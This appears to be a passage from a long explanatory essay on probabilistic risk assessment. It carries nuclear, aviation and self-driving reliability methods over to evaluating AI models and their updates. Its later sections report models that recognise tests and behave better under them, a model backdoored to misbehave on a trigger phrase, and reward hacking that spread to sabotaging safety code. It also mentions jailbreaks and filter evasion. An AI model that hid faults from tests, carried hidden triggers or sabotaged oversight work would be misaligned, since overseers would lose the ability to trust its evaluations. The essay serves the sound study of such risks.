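The proposal has an advantage over engineering judgement because numbers are easier to add up than repeated findings that an increase was "minimal". But it would make more decisions depend on the operator's own model, without the NRC reviewing the individual change beforehand. Comments closed on 31 August, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, expected the Commission to review a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027. In October the NRC finalised a different rule, on data from government demonstration reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* describes it as the first major reactor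 rule change completed under the same presidential order.

### Learning from accidents that almost happened

Meltdowns are too rare to show whether a plant's calculated risk is right, so the NRC also studies events that could have led to one. It started its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, after an outside review of the Reactor Safety Study recommended more attention to such events. Analysts enter an actual failure into a model of the plant and calculate how likely core damage was, given that failure. The NRC counts an event as a precursor if this probability, or the increase in it, is at least 1 in a million, and as a "significant" precursor if either is at least 1 in 1,000.

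Suppose the once-a-decade event happens and one pump fails, but the other works and prevents core damage. If failures are independent, the second pump had a 1% chance of failing too. If 5% of failures are shared, the chance was 5.9%, because the first failure might have had a cause that also affected the second pump. Either probability is high enough to make the event a significant precursor, even though no damage occurred.

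The risk from a broken pump can exceed the threshold even if the pump is never needed. If one pump is broken for a month before anyone notices, the chance of needing it in that month is about 1 in 120. Multiplying that by a 1% chance that the other pump fails gives about 8 in 100,000, well above the threshold.

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a cavity through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid. Only a thin steel lining was holding back the high-pressure water. The NRC estimated that the damage and related problems had raised the probability of core damage by about 6 in 1,000 over a year. The plant had operated without an accident while these problems developed, so the danger was not visible in its accident record.

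The programme's first large report, in 1982, identified 169 precursors from 1969 to 1979 and used them to estimate that severe core damage had occurred once every 220 to 590 reactor-years, far more often than the Reactor Safety Study had predicted. Industry reviewers thought the estimate was much too high. Precursors provide more data than meltdowns, but analysts still need the plant model to estimate what might have happened next. If the model omits a common cause of several failures, it will make near-accidents look less dangerous than they were.

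### The British two-part case for software

A fault tree needs a failure probability for every component, but there is no reliable figure for the software in a reactor's protection system. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation asks for a safety case with two parts for this software.

The first part, production excellence, concerns how the developers made the software. They must show that they followed suitable standards from specification to commissioning, controlled quality, and tested every function. If the inspectors find a weakness in this process, the developers must take further measures to address it.

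The second part is independent confidence-building measures, in which people outside the development team examine the finished product, preferably with different methods and tools. They might analyse the code without running it, check that the compiled program matches the source code, or test the program on thousands of randomly chosen demands that resemble real ones. The regulator wants both kinds of evidence because a good process can still produce a faulty program, and tests can miss faults that a careful process would have prevented.

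British assessors are also reluctant to accept a claim that a single software system fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needs a lower risk has to add protection that works differently. Sizewell B, a reactor that started up in 1995, has a computer-based primary protection system and a secondary system that uses no software. The secondary system can shut the reactor down even if a fault disables every computer in the primary system.

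The independent team must check the version that will go into service, so its results do not automatically cover a changed version. A small change to a protection system might require repeating only some of the checks. After changing a model's weights, an AI developer could reuse mainly the evidence about its own process.

### Whether meltdowns have been more frequent than predicted

In *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (2016), Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette argue that nuclear risk assessments have been too optimistic. They analysed 216 accidents and smaller incidents and estimated that an accident at least as costly as Fukushima was more likely than not to occur within 60 to 150 years, and one at least as costly as Three Mile Island within 10 to 20 years. They measured severity mainly by cost, and most of the events did not damage a core, so their results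 are better evidence about expensive accidents than about core damage frequency.

The record of meltdowns allows a rough check. By the mid-2020s, commercial reactors had operated for about 20,000 reactor-years worldwide and had three major core-melt accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. If the average frequency had been 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, we would expect two such accidents, with about a 32% chance of three or more. If it had been 1 in 100,000, the chance of three or more would have been only about 1 in 900. Counting each of the three Fukushima reactors separately, or including smaller meltdowns such as the one at the Fermi reactor in 1966, raises the observed frequency.

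So the record is compatible with 1 in 10,000, the NRC's benchmark, but not with an average of 1 in 100,000 for all the reactors that have operated. Defenders reply that nobody should use this average to judge a particular plant. Chernobyl's reactor could surge in power under conditions that would slow most other reactors down, and it lacked the kind of containment that Western plants have. Operators also made many changes after each accident. Both are good reasons to expect a lower frequency at a modern plant, but they don't show how much lower.

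Downer anticipated this reply in *Disowning Fukushima* (2014), observing that defenders of risk assessment explain each accident in a way that protects the method. They say that the assessment never covered such a large tsunami, that other plants are different, that the operators broke the rules, or that engineers have since corrected the problem. Each explanation may be true, but people near a plant also face the risks that the assessment omits. And if defenders can set aside every accident, no accident can count as evidence against their figures.

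His criticism weakens claims about a plant's total risk more than claims about how much risk a change adds. If the assessments before and after a valve replacement both omit large tsunamis, the omission hardly affects the difference between them. The calculated increase can therefore be useful even when the total is wrong. It is less reliable if the change affects something that the assessment omits, or if the omitted event could disable the new part along with others.

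### Applying the method to AI

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) proposes a version of the method for AI systems. Assessors start with a system's capabilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how these could lead to harm, and estimate the likelihood and severity of each pathway. In late 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, modelled cyberattacks that use AI. It divided attacks into steps and used expert estimates of how much AI would improve an attacker's chances at each step.

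These methods make assumptions explicit, so another assessor can challenge one number without rejecting the whole estimate. But they do not supply records like those nuclear analysts use to estimate pump failures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* acknowledges that the most dependable numerical assurances would have to be provable.

The most basic missing input is a list of initiating events, which is as hard to write for a general assistant as the list of failure conditions used in aviation. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* notes that language models can also fail in ways that hide their errors. Nuclear analysts can count the sequences that end in core damage, but AI assessors have no single outcome to count and may need to combine a cyberattack, a harmful biological experiment and wider effects on society.

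Frequencies are also hard to estimate. Suppose people ask a service for help with serious attacks 1,000 times a year, and two independent filters each miss 1 in 100 of these requests. One request would get past both filters about every ten years. If instead 5% of each filter's misses are shared, one would get through about every 20 months. The shared portion could easily be higher if the developer trained both filters on similar data, a problem that also affects separate safety monitors. Neither estimate would hold once an attacker found wording that defeats both filters and passed it to others.

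AI developers can test software much more often than plant engineers can test pumps. With the figures in this example, about 17,000 realistic test requests would produce ten joint failures on average, enough for a rough estimate of how often the filters fail together. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of requests and the versions that the developer tested.

Estimating the effect of an update is harder still. The NRC expects analysts to identify which parts of a plant's risk assessment a change affects. When an operator replaces a valve, the unaffected parts cancel out of the calculation of added risk. An AI developer could often isolate the effect of a new tool or permission in the same way, by adding the actions it makes possible. But new model weights could change the probability of nearly every branch at once and create sequences that the old assessment did not contain. The parts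 that cancel out for a valve replacement might then change the most, so the developer would need a new estimate of the total risk before it could say how much the update had added.

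## What testing before release can show about rare failures

A developer that cannot trace the effects of new weights can still test the new version before release. Testing finds common faults well, but rare faults require far more of it. In the early 1990s, researchers calculated that testing aircraft software long enough to show directly how rarely it fails would be impractical. Language models are easier to test because developers can run many copies at once and read the probability a model assigns to each possible next word. Researchers have recently used these advantages to estimate failure rates too low for ordinary tests to detect.

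### Three billion hours

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli modelled software failures as occurring at a constant rate per hour, so the rule of three applies to hours as it does to demands. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a billion per hour requires three billion failure-free hours, as calculated earlier for airliners. Running day and night, one computer would need 340,000 years to complete those hours, and ten thousand computers would need 34 years.

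Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles for self-driving cars also depends on there being no fatal accidents during the test. If one happens, the distance needed for the same bound rises to about 435 million miles.

Butler and Finelli noticed an exception for systems that rarely receive input. If a system receives one input a month and engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, they could expect to finish testing in 16 days, compared with over a million years for a flight-control computer. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because real-time systems are rarely so slow.

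Being able to run thousands of test conversations at once doesn't make language models another exception, because users also send requests in parallel. A large company can run three million tests and, if none fails, bound the failure rate at one in a million per request. But to be 95% confident that the chance of any failure during a release is below 1%, a developer needs 300 failure-free tests for every request the release will handle, however fast its computers are. A service with 100 million requests a day and a new version every 25 days would need 750 billion tests per version.

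### Attempts to manage with fewer tests

Engineers can try to learn more from each failure by fixing the fault and tracking how fast the failure rate falls. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experimental program that failed on 98% of inputs after its first fix and on fewer than 0.1% after its sixth. If that trend continued, the program would be good enough for flight after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing at ten inputs a second.

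*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same diminishing returns in a real command and control system. Nearly 12 times as much testing made the average time between failures only 3.7 times as long. Testing first finds the faults that cause errors often, and leaves those that cause them rarely. In data the paper cites from several large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

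Developers can also have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. As with an aircraft's backup channels, this protects against failures only to the extent that the versions fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. A developer also can't easily show that shared failures are rare. Butler and Finelli calculate that versions that fail together once in ten million hours would probably not do so in 100 years of testing.

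A developer might also point to its record with earlier products. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded all *n* times it was used, and an assessor knows nothing else about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After twelve good releases, the next one therefore has a 7% chance of missing its target. Similarly, an assessor with no earlier opinion who has seen a thousand hours without a failure can give only even odds that the next thousand will also be free of failures.

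Littlewood and Strigini conclude that confidence in an extremely low failure rate must come mostly from what the assessor had good reason to believe before testing. They do not claim that the limit is the same for every system. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, they accept that cheap computing has made much longer simulated tests possible. But as the number of tests grows, the remaining doubt is increasingly about whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results is correct.

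Testing can support more modest reliability claims. The computer-based protection system at Sizewell B originally had to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that nuclear experts could not agree that the evidence supported this figure. A review found that 1 in 1,000 would be enough to meet the plant's safety target, partly because the plant could rely more on the simpler secondary system. After the regulator had licensed the reactor, realistic testing supported the 1 in 1,000 figure with high confidence.

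### Doubt about the safety argument

When tests cannot reach the required level, a developer has to argue from design and analysis, and the argument itself may be wrong. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (2024), give a simple formula for this. Let *p* be the assessor's confidence that the argument is right, *q*ₗ the failure rate it claims, and *q*ₕ the worst plausible rate if it is wrong. The probability of an accident on the next demand is then at most

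*p* × *q*ₗ + (1 − *p*) × *q*ₕ.

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a new aircraft fails at most once in a billion flights, and thinks it fails at most once in 1,000 flights if the argument for that claim is wrong. The 1% doubt contributes up to 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000, to the probability of failure per flight. The case where the argument is right adds only about one in a billion, so the total bound is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times worse than the claim. Halving the doubt would halve this bound, but strengthening the claim to one in a trillion would barely change it.

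The safety claim for the 737 MAX turned out to be badly wrong. Boeing's calculations rested on a mistaken classification, so making them more precise would not have helped.

The formula gives an even weaker bound if the assessor can't justify a worst case better than certain failure. Then 99% confidence supports a bound of only about 1 in 100. To justify a bound of about 1 in 1,000, an assessor would have to be 99.9% confident in a much stronger bound, such as 1 in 100,000.

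Accident-free operation gradually lowers the bound on the failure rate. An assessor who starts 80% confident that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 can accept a bound of 1 in 10,000 after about 1,000 accident-free demands. A large AI service handles that many requests in a second, so it would soon reveal a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 if anyone could recognise the failures. The greater danger is a fault rare enough to go unseen in early use but likely to cause a failure before the next release. The risk per release is then roughly equal to the assessor's doubt about the claimed rate.

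The 99% and the 1 in 1,000 are illustrative. Bishop and colleagues want companies and regulators to find out how often past safety claims were wrong, and how badly. Without such records, an assessor who reports 99% confidence is guessing at the most important number.

### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

Unlike a flight computer, a language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal 9,999 times and a dangerous answer once. The probability of the dangerous answer is evidence about rare failures, but an ordinary test records only a pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead measure the probability that each query produces a dangerous answer, and use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the model's behaviour over many more queries. Most of the team worked at Anthropic.

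1. Collect a sample of queries, perhaps 1,000, from the same source as the queries the model will receive in use.
2. Measure the probability *p* that each query produces the unwanted behaviour.
3. Keep the ten queries with the highest probabilities, since these usually account for most of the risk.
4. Convert each *p* to −ln(−ln *p*) and plot it against the logarithm of how rare such a risky query is. Extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually large values, gives reasons to expect roughly a straight line.
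5. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in service, and convert the result back to a probability.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million (10^−6) chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 (10^−4) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the straight-line trend holds, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the riskiest of 10,000 queries would have a chance of about 1 in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 1 in 60. A developer could forecast this even though the model had refused every test query.

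Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 queries for each substance. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, which had not been trained to act as assistants. In a separate experiment, they gave a newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet 100,000 different system prompts and multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere.

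| Forecast | Queries or prompts tested | Queries or prompts forecast | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest chance that any query produces a specified harmful answer | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | Factor of 50 |
| Chance of at least one such answer, with one reply per query | 1,000 | 10,000 to 500,000 | Factor of 20 |
| Highest chance that any system prompt leads to a misaligned choice | 100 to 1,000 | 10,000 to 90,000 | About 15% |

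A factor of 50 is a large error, but the probabilities ranged over many powers of ten. When the team used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the converted probabilities, did worse. It underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method. Underestimates are the dangerous errors because they make a model look safer than it is.

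For the harmful answers, the team mostly measured the probability of one exact sentence. This takes little compute, but it misses every other wording of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, they sampled at least 100 full replies to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword that indicated a harmful answer. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the riskiest query would elicit the keyword more than half the time.

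These forecasts have no confidence level, so they are not strict bounds. The largest covers 500,000 queries, which a service with 100 million requests a day receives in about seven minutes. Jones and colleagues expect the line to continue to much larger numbers of queries, but they would have had to generate millions or billions to check. Butler and Finelli's warning about falling failure rates applies here too, because a trend that fits measurable rates may not hold for rates too low to measure.

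### Sampling answers that a model rarely gives

To use this method on real answers, a developer needs a way to measure a very small *p* with little compute. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) first shows how much testing a single reply to each question can miss. The team put 313 harmful questions to five small open models, without using any tricks to get around the models' safeguards. When they took only the most likely reply to each question, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. The range for the other four models was 0.3% to 16.6% in the first test and 18% to 99.5% in the second.

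Ten thousand replies per question are too many for routine testing, so the team used importance sampling, a standard way to estimate the probability of rare events. They made an unsafe version of the model, less likely to refuse, by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations. They sampled answers from this version and corrected their estimate for the change.

Suppose the original model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 replies and the unsafe version gives it once in ten. The answer is 1,000 times as likely in the unsafe version, so each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. In 500 samples the team would expect about 50 occurrences, which add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, the correct rate. Sampling 500 replies from the original model would usually produce no harmful answers.

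The method works only if the unsafe version gives the same kinds of harmful answers as the original. If its answers differ too much, a few with enormous weights can dominate the estimate. The team reduced this problem by mixing the two models' word probabilities, or by switching to the original model after the first few words.

The method's results generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary replies, while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The models tested were Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Olmo-3-7B and Phi-4. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts on two of these models, though it was tested with only 20 questions for each behaviour.

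The agreement is weak evidence about the rarest answers. If 10 of 10,000 replies are harmful, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. If none are, it could plausibly be anything below about 1 in 3,300. The team estimated that Phi-4 would answer one question harmfully about five times in a trillion, a rate too low to check by ordinary sampling. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers often lack.

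Other researchers have estimated low probabilities in simpler settings. In 2024 Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton studied how often randomly generated prompts make a small language model choose one particular word. Importance sampling did better than a method that extrapolates from the model's internal scores. Dorman and colleagues (2026) used a different sampling method on a model trained to write children's stories, but they looked for unusual levels of readability, not harm. No one has yet shown that these methods work for the long series of actions that today's agents take. Angell and colleagues explain how to extend their method to longer conversations and to models that reason before replying, but they tested it only on single replies from models that do not reason first.

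### Queries that differ from the test

All these estimates depend on the queries in the test, so they can miss risks that appear when a question is worded differently. Angell and colleagues used another model to produce 25 rewordings of each of 309 questions, which weren't designed to defeat the safeguards. For one question about spreading xenophobia, rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

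The team then used 30% of the reworded questions to forecast the riskiest of the other 70%, and the forecasts were accurate. This was an easy test of how well the method handles unfamiliar questions, because with 25 versions of each question and a random split, nearly every question in the 70% would have had another version in the 30%. Real users also ask about subjects that nobody thought to include in the test.

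Jones and colleagues did not study such differences. They suggest drawing test queries from past use or a small trial, which should help while people keep using the model in the same way. But people use a more capable model for new tasks, and past queries are least informative about those tasks.

Similar test queries also make the evidence look stronger than it is. If a developer writes 1,000 questions and makes 1,000 trivial variants of each, a million passes may provide little more evidence than 1,000. The bound could then be closer to 3 in 1,000 than 3 in a million. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) considers an assessor who allows for the possibility that successive results are related, as when a self-driving car enters bad weather and makes one mistake after another. In some cases, a perfect record then justifies less confidence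 than a record with a few failures. Plausibly, this is because scattered failures show that the results do not simply come in clusters, which a perfect record cannot show. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) reports that even small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

Attackers undermine these estimates, as they do canary results. The simplest attack is to repeat a query. If a query has a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, someone who sends it 10,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one. Jones and colleagues can account for repetition in a forecast if they know how many attempts to expect, but they can't account for an attacker who studies each refusal and changes the next query.

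### Models that recognise tests

The methods also depend on a model behaving the same way in tests as in real use. Ordinary software can break this condition too. Volkswagen engineers, for example, deliberately wrote software for diesel cars that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them. A language model can learn to tell tests from real use even if no one intends it to, because tests often contain artificial details.

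In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, meaning that given one random example of each kind, it would rate the test as more test-like 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and people scored 0.92.

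Models sometimes notice that they are being tested without being asked. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test in about 13% of conversations with an automated auditor, and it may have suspected more without saying so. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with such suspicions, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests, which suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised them as tests. More capable models may well recognise tests more reliably.

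A clean test record is weaker evidence if the model can distinguish tests from real use. Suppose a model has a fault that appears only when it classifies a situation as real, and it misclassifies one test in 20 as real. A million clean tests then contain only 50,000 that could have revealed the fault, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate rises from 3 in a million to 60 in a million. If the model classifies every test correctly, no number of clean tests limits the fault's rate in real use. Importance sampling doesn't solve this, because it estimates how the model would respond to the test query, which still contains any signs that it is a test.

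Developers can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real requests, with users' permission and with personal details removed. But for agents, they must also simulate the results of each action, as in shadow running. Needham and colleagues found that both models and people recognised tests of agents more easily than tests of chat, so test results are weaker evidence about agents, which can do the most damage.

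## Whether evidence of safety survives an update

A developer that cannot test a new version for long enough may want to rely on the old version's record. If the old model handled billions of requests without a catastrophe and the new one is much the same, that record should be some evidence that the new one is safe. The strength of that evidence depends on how sure the developer can be that the update made nothing worse.

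### All or nothing

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) reports that assessors often either count the old record in full or discard it. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts a record of past use only for an identical system under identical conditions (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021, *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*).

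Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, and its old version ran for 25 days without a severe failure. Assuming someone would have noticed any such failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.2 severe failures per billion requests. A developer that reuses this record in full can claim the same bound for the new version at launch, but one that discards it needs another 25 days without a severe failure, and by then the next version may be due.

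Salako and colleagues think the strict rule wastes useful evidence, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. But reusing all the old evidence is the more dangerous mistake, because the old record contains no information about a fault that the update introduced. Pooling the records of ten versions makes it harder to see how little anyone knows about the tenth.

Jaradat, Graydon and Bate (2014), in *An Approach to Maintaining Safety Case Evidence After A System Change*, proposed a way to automate part of change impact analysis, which can save some of the old evidence. Developers would label each piece of evidence with the versions of the designs and documents behind it, so that software could flag outdated evidence. For a language model with new weights, such a tool would flag every test of the model's behaviour, because they all used the old weights.

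### Reasons to believe that a new version is no worse

A middle course is for the assessor to state how confident they are that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's. They then use conservative Bayesian inference to draw the most pessimistic conclusion that fits this belief and both versions' records.

Salako and colleagues describe several kinds of evidence for such a belief. The strongest is that the update only added an independent protective device. The new system fails only on demands where the old one would also have failed, so its failure rate cannot be higher. The exception is when the device itself causes harm, as the loose piece of zirconium did at the Fermi reactor.

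Fixing a known fault gives weaker grounds for confidence, because a fix sometimes introduces a new fault. Replacing the whole system with one built by better methods gives even weaker grounds in one respect, because better methods produce better systems only on average, and this new system may be unusually poor or the old one unusually good. Salako and colleagues want assessors to base their confidence on history, such as how often similar fixes have made similar systems less reliable.

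An AI developer that adds a filter which can only block answers is close to the first case. A developer that releases new weights is closer to the last, because it has replaced the model with the product of a training process that it believes is better, and must allow for an unlucky result.

### Why the new version may need more driving than the old one

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, work through this for self-driving cars. American drivers caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and the assessor wants 95% confidence that a car does no worse. Before road testing, the assessor is 90% sure that the car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. With this prior belief, 69 million miles without a death are enough, about a quarter of the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated without using a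 prior belief.

The manufacturer then updates the car after exactly 69 million miles without a death. How far the new version must drive without a death depends heavily on how confident the assessor is in the update.

| Confidence that the new version is no worse | Further miles needed without a death |
|---|---|
| 100% | None |
| 99% | About 19 million |
| 80% | About 170 million |

In the last row, the new version must drive more than twice as far as the old one did, even though the old version has a long clean record and the assessor thinks the update was probably harmless. Zhao and colleagues call this an apparent paradox.

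It comes from the most pessimistic set of beliefs that fits what the assessor has said. With 80% confidence in the update, those beliefs are:

- a 70% chance that both versions meet the strict goal;
- a 10% chance that both are slightly more dangerous than human drivers;
- a 20% chance that the old version is nearly perfect and the new one is slightly more dangerous than human drivers.

The 69 million clean miles count against the second possibility, since a car that dangerous would have had only a 47% chance of completing them without a death. They don't help rule out the third, because a nearly perfect old version would have completed them easily. The chance that the new version is too dangerous therefore falls only from 30% to 26%. The old version needed less evidence because it began its road tests with only 10% doubt about its safety.

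Assessing the new version from scratch, without evidence from the old one, would take only 69 million miles. But the assessor would first need to be 90% sure, from design work and testing, that the new version meets the strict goal. That is a stronger belief than that the new version is probably no worse than its predecessor.

A longer record for the old version would not help much either. With 80% confidence in the update, the formula requires the new version to drive at least about 160 million more miles, however far the old version has driven. With 99% confidence, the new version needs no further driving if the old one has driven 93 million clean miles.

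An assessor needs much more confidence than this when the possible failures are catastrophic. The target in an earlier example was a risk of less than 1 in 52,000 per release. Suppose the assessor has no other evidence about the new version and can't rule out that a worse version would cause a catastrophe before it is replaced. To meet the target, they must be about 99.998% sure that the update made nothing worse.

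### When a longer record lowers confidence

Salako and colleagues also consider an assessor who is 90% sure that each version meets the strict goal. They round the human death rate to one per 100 million miles. With 95% confidence that the new version is no worse than the old one, their formula gives these results before the new version has driven any miles.

| Miles driven by the old version without a death | Confidence that the new version is as safe as human drivers |
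|---|---|
| 75.5 million | 92% |
| 460 million | 94% |
| 7.55 billion | 89% |

Beyond 460 million miles, the more the old version drives without a death, the less confident the assessor becomes in the new one. A car that just met the strict goal would have only a 47% chance of driving 7.55 billion miles without a death, so such a record suggests that the old version is better than the goal and close to perfect. Under the pessimistic set of beliefs, if the old version is nearly perfect, the new one is dangerous.

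Salako and colleagues expect readers to object to this belief because experience rarely supports it, but nothing the assessor has said rules it out. The assessor could add the assumption that the chance of a harmful update doesn't depend on how good the old version was. They would have to justify this, and it may not be true of a nearly perfect system, which an update can improve only slightly but could make much worse. Assuming it only approximately weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

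The wording of a "no worse" claim can therefore greatly change the answer. Salako and colleagues warn assessors not to choose whichever wording gives the most favourable result.

### Winter driving as evidence about summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues published a further example in August 2026, in which a car has driven in one city through autumn and winter and an assessor wants to know how safe it will be there in spring and summer. The evidence consists of scenarios, which are short sequences of events on the road. Adverse scenarios, such as heavy traffic in poor light, make up 14% of scenarios in autumn and winter and 9% in spring and summer.

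The assessor is 80% sure that the car fails in at most 1 in 10,000 scenarios in each season, and 90% sure that summer is no worse than winter. The aim is to show that the car fails in at most 1 in 1,000 summer scenarios. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the authors calculate 84.4% confidence that it meets this target if there is no winter record, and 89.9% if it also completed 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure. They estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. More winter evidence soon stops helping, because it cannot remove the doubt about whether summer is worse.

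The exact figures may be too favourable. The paper omits the proof, and the 2021 formula gives 84.7%, not the paper's 89.9%. The formula's result also never rises above about 86%, however many winter scenarios the car completes. On either calculation, the old record helps a little but eventually stops helping.

A change of season is also an easier case than a software update, because the car stays the same. Suppose it fails in 1 in 1,000 adverse scenarios and 1 in 100,000 ordinary ones. Its overall failure rate is then about 1 in 6,700 in winter and 1 in 10,000 in summer. As long as the car fails more often in adverse scenarios, weather and traffic statistics are enough to show that summer is safer, even if nobody knows its exact failure rates.

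Now suppose an update in summer raises the failure rate in ordinary scenarios to 1 in 10,000. The overall rate becomes about 1 in 5,500, which is worse than in winter, even though the weather has improved just as much. The statistics about scenarios therefore no longer support the claim. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work.

### Side effects of training a language model

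To claim that a new language model is no worse than the previous one, a developer needs some reason to think that training changed only what they intended. Experiments with fine-tuning (training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples) give little support for this assumption.

In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of harmful test requests that the model fully answered rose from about 5% to about 30%, even though the examples were not meant to weaken its safeguards. Training on ten deliberately harmful examples removed most of the safeguards.

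In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 programming examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. On a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the model then gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples to have the user ask for insecure code for a security class, so the flawed code alone did not cause it.

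They also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the request contained a particular phrase. It gave misaligned answers to the unrelated questions when the phrase was present and almost never otherwise. Anyone who compared it with the original without knowing the phrase would probably have concluded that it was no worse.

These researchers trained their models on unusual data, but in late 2025 Anthropic reported a related result from programming tasks it had used in real training. Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on such tasks. Once the model had learned to cheat in training, it also tried to sabotage code for safety research 12% of the time. Ordinary safety training on conversations made it behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting prevented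 most of the spread from cheating to other misbehavior.

None of these experiments measures how often a normal update makes a model more dangerous. The researchers were looking for harmful side effects, and developers can reverse some of them. OpenAI found in 2025 that a few hundred good examples could largely restore a model that narrow training had corrupted. But the experiments do undermine the assumption that a small change to the training data causes only a small change in behaviour, and a developer would need that assumption to reuse most of the old evidence.

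### Better in some respects and worse in others

Updates to commercial models have mixed effects too. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. The newer version was much better at resisting a well-known jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat its safeguards. But its accuracy at deciding whether a number was prime fell from 84% to 51%. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor examined the first release of these results and argued that the model had not lost an ability, because both versions were mostly guessing and the usual guess had changed from "prime" to "not prime". The change could still have broken software that relied on the old behaviour.

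A developer could follow Salako and colleagues' advice and count how often its past updates made things worse, but it would need a long record. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, it could be 99% confident that the next update will be harmless only after 98 harmless updates in a row. The count would also leave out any regressions the developer didn't notice.

A developer could instead test the two versions side by side. If the old version fails once in 10,000 requests, about 250,000 tests of each version will usually reveal a doubling of that rate. If it fails once in a million, the same comparison takes about 25 million tests of each. Side-by-side testing can therefore support a "no worse" claim about fairly common failures, but not about the very rare ones, where developers most want to reuse old evidence.

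The choice of tests also matters. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, released in September 2026, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one test, Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks that hid instructions in outside material, compared with 96.23% for Sol. OpenAI also tested both models on prompts designed to jailbreak earlier models, and on difficult conversations that its existing models had not handled well. Astra did better, but tests chosen to target older models' weaknesses favour the newer model.

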